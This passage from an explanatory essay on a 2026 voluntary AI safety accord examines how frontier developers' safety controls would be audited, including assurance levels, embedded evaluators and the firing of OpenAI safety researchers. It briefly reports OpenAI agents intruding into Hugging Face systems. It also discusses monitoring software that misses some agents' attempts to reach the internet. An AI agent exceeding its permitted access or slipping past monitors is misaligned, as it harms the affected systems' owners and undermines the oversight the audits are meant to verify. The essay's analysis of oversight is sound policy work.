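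Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to apply. This gives the auditor time to learn how the company works. If the auditors also recorded how well the controls worked in January, before the standards were in place, a later audit could show what the standards had changed. The earlier cases in AI lack such a baseline.

But a company that hires an auditor first has to choose one without knowing exactly what expertise the job requires. The statement says the controls will cover "critical areas", but these are not yet fully defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A firm that is good at detecting intrusions may know little about biological weapons. An auditor hired early may also help write the standards and later have to judge its own advice. ISO guards against this by banning auditors from recommending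 specific solutions, but the accord has no such rule.

The government may also decide what to do next before it has seen any results. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline.

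### Working "as intended"

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is a more practical question than whether the company has the right documents. The auditor can answer it by testing the controls.

Suppose a developer runs software that watches its AI agents during tests and raises an alarm if one tries to reach the internet. Under the developer's standard, the software should catch 90% of attempts. The auditor stages 200 attempts and the software catches 184, or 92%, so the control is working as intended.

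The software still misses 8% of attempts, or about four a month if the agents make 50 real attempts. The auditor could report this figure, but the accord gives no basis for calling it too high, because the company decides what it intends. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. The accord does say that the controls should ensure models do not enter systems in unintended ways. A strict auditor might argue that a 90% target falls short of that promise, and the company could reply that no control is perfect.

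The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to set a common minimum for the audits, which would let outsiders compare one company's audit with another's. Until they do, the audits could vary widely in difficulty.

### Who hires the auditor and who sees the report

The accord and the December statement give partial answers to the questions one would ask about any audit.

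| Question | Public answer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company |
| Who pays? | Not stated, but the company does the hiring |
| What does the auditor measure? | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Against which standard? | The company's own, due by 31 January |
| Who sees the result? | The board committee, with no promise to publish |
| What happens after a failure? | The company is supposed to fix the problem, with no stated penalty |

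The auditor's incentives would therefore resemble those under Gujarat's old system. Six large companies could easily afford a common fund like the one that paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and some already work for one of the six.

The government could do the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed framework under which CAISI, a federal centre for testing AI, would evaluate models before release and private assessors would carry out other checks. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But it also points to the risk of relying on an understaffed agency. Under the framework,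 CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

The accord says its four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but neither group can judge an audit without seeing it. Of the five items due by the end of January, the companies agreed to announce only the roadmap, so it may be the only one that outsiders can examine directly.

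A company that ignored its auditor could still face consequences from elsewhere. The task force warned AI companies in October that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate corrections, though it did not say how it would respond. Emil Michael, one of its vice-chairs, is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

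Lawsuits are a more immediate threat. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, according to Duball. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers can reduce the risks. Liability could make companies take an auditor's warning seriously, because a plaintiff might later obtain it. The same risk could also lead companies to prefer auditors who put little in writing.

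### Graded levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for filling these gaps appeared eight months before the accord. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should verify developers' claims about safety and security using confidential information, and should judge the whole company instead of single models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

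- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about particular systems. This would be the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. This would be the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
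- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave still less to trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The accord sets no minimum depth for audits, so a company could meet its promise with an audit at AAL-1 or below. If every report had to state its level, customers would at least know whether the auditor had examined the company's records or relied mostly on its statements. The levels would not make a company choose a deeper audit, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments create a reason to do so by requiring audits of the developers they buy from.

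An auditor doing an AAL-2 audit of the monitoring software in the example might interview the engineers, inspect the alarm records and choose its own tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria. An auditor could then report that a 90% target was too low, which the accord doesn't clearly provide for.

Audit findings can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the developer replaced the model that its monitoring software relies on, the 92% result would no longer count. Periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture would continue alongside automated checks and reviews after major releases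 or incidents.

To protect auditors' independence, they recommend:

- compulsory disclosure of financial ties between auditors and developers
- standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry
- urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients
- an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

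They model the last idea on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or an edited version. Some secrecy is reasonable, but editing can make a company look better than it is, as METR's review of Anthropic suggested. An auditor should have the right to say publicly when omissions change the overall impression.

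Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain work if governments adopted the paper's recommendations, so the recommendations deserve close examination. However, several of them, such as waiting periods and an overseer that could revoke accreditation, would restrict auditors too.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside companies

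In September 2026, Amodei called for every frontier developer to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Unlike an annual auditor, an embedded evaluator could learn of a release decision while staff were still debating it, and might notice a warning that was left out of the official records.

Evaluators who spend every day with a company's engineers may come to trust them too much. Rotating the evaluators would help, and so would having a second team based elsewhere repeat some of their work.

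In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The accord lacks such consequences. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault can tell the board committee, but under a law like this, the government could also use the finding to help decide whether training may continue.

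Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei argues that voluntary steps like this spread through competition for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in it. A promise without penalties could plausibly influence competitors this way, but the evidence is a chief executive's account of their own company. Competition for staff would also be a poor way to spread practices that recruits cannot see or that make a company lose its lead.

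Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* deals more directly with secrecy. It proposes that each frontier developer publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of them. Governments and industry would set standards for the evaluators and ensure they had enough money and access. METR's review of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish serious criticism under such an arrangement.

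### Do audit rules favour large firms?

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules. According to Axios, Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself.

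The cost of an audit gives the objection some force. If an audit cost $3 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $30 billion a year and 10% from a start-up that earns $30 million. The start-up might have to buy access to a larger company's model instead of building its own.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, as California does. Brundage and colleagues likewise reserve their stricter near-term level for the companies closest to the frontier. The objection is weaker against the proposed speed limits, because a company that had to wait 60 to 90 days before using its strongest model for research would give competitors time to catch up. Anthropic, as one of the leaders, would be among the first to wait.

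Exemptions do not determine who writes the rules. If the six signatories agree on best practices among themselves and Congress later makes these law, smaller companies will have to follow standards they did not help draft. The large companies could favour methods that suit their own systems, even if none of them intends to shut out competitors.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects for a different reason. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and favours regulation that changes companies' incentives. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. This supports giving the decisions to a public body, and isn't an objection to outside audits.

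### The dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after the accord was signed, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

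*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI's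 communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot check it against the company's policies. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient.

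The dispute matters for the accord because auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look. An engineer may know that a team switched off an alarm because it kept interrupting tests, and an auditor who reads only the official records might never find out. If staff think they could lose their jobs for speaking candidly, they will probably say less, even if the company never meant to silence them. OpenAI still has good reason to control what information leaves the company, since careless sharing could expose security weaknesses or customers' data.

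Clear rules, agreed before an audit begins, would serve both interests. They could state which information evaluators may see, let staff speak to them without a manager present, and send disputes about confidentiality to the board committee. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to interview staff, and they propose secure arrangements such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. They also propose legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. The accord's four commitments include no such rules, so each company will have to settle them with the auditor it hires.
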